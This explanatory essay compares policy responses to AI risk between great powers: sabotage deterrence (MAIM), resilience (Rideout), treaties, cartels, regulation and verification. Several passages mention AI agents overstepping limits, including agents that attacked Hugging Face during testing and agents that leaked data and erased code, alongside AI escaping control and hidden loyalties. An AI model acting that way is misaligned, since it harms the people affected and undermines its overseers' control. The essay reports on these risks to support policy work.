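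Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence as well as talk. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by spying and secretly interfering with training, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally to missiles. If every government knew that its rivals would do this, none would gain much by trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivalry between the great powers already works roughly like this, because AI projects are easy to sabotage.

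To make it more stable, they would have governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also have governments keep advanced chips away from terrorists and other malicious groups, and build more chips at home to depend less on Taiwan.

RAND's main criticism comes from Michael Mazarr, who doubts that such a threat is believable without nuclear weapons, and a threat to use those over a data centre would be hard to take seriously. Nuclear deterrence also relies on a promise to retaliate after an attack, which everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so it has to judge how close a secret project is to success.

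That judgement would often be wrong. Suppose a rival has 20 large AI projects, of which only one is a real bid for dominance. If spies recognise that one 90% of the time and wrongly suspect each of the others 10% of the time, they will raise 2.8 alarms on average, 1.9 of them about harmless projects. A government that acted on every alarm would sabotage about two harmless projects for each dangerous one, risking retaliation each time.

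Frelinger and Mueller would make sabotage less worthwhile by making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their AGI Rideout strategy for RAND borrows from the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that can ride out a nuclear attack will have enough weapons left to respond, so its government needn't fire at the first alarm. Under their strategy, the United States would try to avoid disaster and keep its options open however AI developed, rather than win the race at all costs or slow it down.

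The earlier example of preventive war shows why this could help. If good defences kept the state's chance of winning after the shift at 0.4 instead of 0.2, it would attack only if it thought the shift was more than 67% likely, up from 22%. The strategy gives a frightened government less to lose from the shift, so neither side has to trust the other's promises.

Rideout would do little to protect against an AI system that escapes its makers' control, because it doesn't change the pace of development. Spare power supplies and scattered data centres would protect an AI system from a rival's missiles, but they might also make it harder for its owners to switch off if they lost control of it. Defences can also frighten a rival. If a country relied on AI-guided missiles to retaliate, a system that blocked them would look to that country like preparation for a first strike.

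### Treaties and cartels

Arms control would address the problem more directly, by reducing what each side has to fear. Dodge and Hochberg oppose it in a 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. According to an analysis from the same publisher, the US think tank NIPP, treaties that count and cap weapons don't suit a technology that improves almost everything a country does. China, according to the same analysis, is behind in the most advanced models and chips, and would gain if it could slow everyone else down while it sped up.

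This is a good reason not to sign a treaty that nobody can check. But if inspectors could check it, a limit on both countries would keep China behind, so the leading country would gain more from the freeze. The treaty could count large data centres or the chips inside them instead of "AI", since these are physical objects and scarce enough to track.

Inspections are harder to time for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and schedule their visits accordingly. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that nobody can yet make such an estimate for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. The article suggests building verification into the chips. A chip could then report how it was being used between visits, although each government would have to trust that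 the other had not tampered with it.

Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that inspectors could separate civilian from military AI. They discuss an "AI cartel", in which the leading AI powers could agree to keep their most capable systems, and the chips needed to build them, out of other hands, much as oil producers agree to restrict supply because each gains from a high price. The powers would not have to settle their own rivalry first. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they both joined the group of suppliers that began restricting nuclear exports after India's 1974 nuclear test.

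A cartel would be most useful against the danger Fearon puts first, small groups with weapons of mass destruction. It would do less to reduce rivalry between its members, unless they also agreed to limits on themselves. Oil cartels have trouble with members who secretly sell more than their share, and a model is far easier to copy in secret than oil is to ship. Excluded countries would also have a strong reason to develop their own AI or steal the members'.

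Even a successful cartel would leave a few governments and companies in control of the most powerful technology in the world. People who fear AI's effects inside societies would want checks on that power first. Legislatures could keep human soldiers and police in positions where they could refuse an unlawful order, and outside auditors could test whether an AI system had secret loyalties. It makes sense to start early, while workers, officials and soldiers still have bargaining power. But a country that kept people in its command system might worry that a fully automated rival could act faster.

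### Ordinary regulation and defence

If AGI is not a threshold, governments don't need to wait for it or plan around it. Banking regulators can set rules for AI that approves loans, medical regulators can test AI that suggests treatments, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures protect people from current and future systems, and specialists who understand each industry can carry them out.

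*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from RAND, argues for this kind of preparation. Jackson borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Putting AI agents into power grids and supply chains would make these systems more complex, and the agents could spread an error before anyone noticed. Agents have already leaked companies' sensitive information and erased their code. Yet in a 2026 Deloitte survey, only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

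Most such accidents would be far smaller than a national catastrophe, but together they could cancel much of the benefit of AI. A country that manages them well might therefore overtake one that adopted AI first. Suppose two countries would each gain 100 a year from AI without accidents. The first loses 40 a year to accidents, while the second starts two years later and loses only 20. The first then gains 60 a year and the second 80, so the second catches up eight years after the first started, when each has gained 480. This gives governments a selfish reason to be careful, which may persuade some who would dismiss a warning about extinction.

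Ordinary regulation has gaps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside an AI company and had not been sold to any customer, so a regulator for each industry could easily miss such a test. This approach also depends on learning from mistakes, which works well for faulty loan software but not for an engineered pandemic or a machine that people can't switch off. It is useful protection against frequent, limited harm, but someone would still have to watch for one-off disasters.

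### Where the remedies conflict

The table sets out eight measures. Whether each is worth its side effects depends partly on how likely someone thinks each danger is.

| Measure | Danger it would lower | Danger it may raise |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | AI that pursues goals nobody intended | Obedient AI could help its owner seize power |
| A limit on capabilities | Loss of control | Secret projects, or a sudden jump when the limit ends |
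| Threats to sabotage rival projects (MAIM) | One state's dominance through AI | War over a project that was harmless |
| Scattered, hardened data centres (Rideout) | Attacks on the AI industry | AI that its owners can't easily switch off |
| An AI cartel | Terrorists and other small groups with dangerous AI | Power in the hands of a few states and companies |
| One central AGI project | Careless competition among companies | A coup, or a rival's attack on the project |
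| Publishing signs of progress | Misjudgement between rivals | Faster copying and closer races |
| Legal limits on automated armies and police | Seizures of power at home | Fear of falling behind a more automated rival |

The views conflict most clearly over a central project. In the earlier example of five companies, the chance that at least one would wrongly release an unsafe system was 41%. With a single project as careful as any one of them, the chance is 10%. Its staff could also test for longer because they would have no domestic competitor, and guards would have one set of models to protect instead of five.

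But whoever controlled that project would control the only advanced AI in the country, so a president or a small group of managers would need far fewer accomplices to seize power. A single site would also be much easier to attack than today's large and varied industry. If rival states ran the project jointly, they would have less reason to attack it. But they would have to trust one another far more than they do now, and the danger of a coup would remain.

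Openness creates a similar problem. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, METR could tell the public that the company's progress had sped up sevenfold. Pachocki admits that the scores also give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and a foreign defence ministry could take them as evidence that it was about to fall behind. How much openness helps depends on what a company reveals. A rival can learn from test scores and the number of chips in a data centre how far a project has got, but not how to copy it. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives everyone the model itself, and nobody can take it back.

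Warnings about AGI are even harder to direct at one audience. A scientist who convinces the public that AGI could soon transform warfare may win support for stricter testing, but may also convince a rival government that its chance to attack is running out. The speaker's emphasis probably matters, because a leader who hears that nobody could control a superintelligence has less reason to want one than a leader who hears that the first country to build one will rule the world. But a warning about losing control can also make a government fear a rival's carelessness, so even a careful warning should come with a proposal for what both countries could do.

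### Measures that all three views can support

A few measures would be useful whichever view is right. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) met with two members of Congress and outside experts to look for such "no-regrets" actions against misuse and loss of control. Verification perhaps has the widest appeal. Enforcing the pause MIRI wants would require it, a government worried about a rival needs it to trust the rival's promises, and a regulator needs it to check that a company runs the tests it reports.

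*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, since states may sign only what they can check. METR's arrangement with Anthropic partly answers the usual objection that inspectors would learn too much. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report, but METR could disclose the removals and whether any findings depended on the missing evidence. The United States and China would find such a deal harder to reach than an American company and an American evaluator did, but they could start with something simple, such as counting chips.

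Better security for model weights would also serve everyone. It would keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and stop a spy from taking a model to a country with weaker safeguards. It would also make a lead in AI last longer, which could worry rivals, so governments should accompany it with some evidence about what the guarded models can do.

The views also agree that humans should control nuclear launches, and the two main rivals have made a start on this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government gives up little by agreeing to this unless it fears that its leaders could not respond in time. But a human can still act on a bad report, as the story of the Chinese ship suggests. Officials would also need to know which parts of their intelligence came from an AI, and have time to check those parts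 against another source.

Incident reporting has already been useful. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search its own records and find similar cases. Safety researchers can use such reports to study how unintended goals arise, and power companies can use them to repair weak points. Governments could use them to avoid blaming one another for what a runaway agent did. Companies will be reluctant to report if each admission brings a lawsuit or a fall in their share price. One possible model is United States aviation, where pilots get limited protection from penalties when they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

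Congress has started with the danger from the models themselves and from people who misuse them. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), its members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would be too late to stop an attack during testing. The draft SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the danger from the models themselves, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Preventing a war over AI would still depend mainly on diplomacy and the armed forces.
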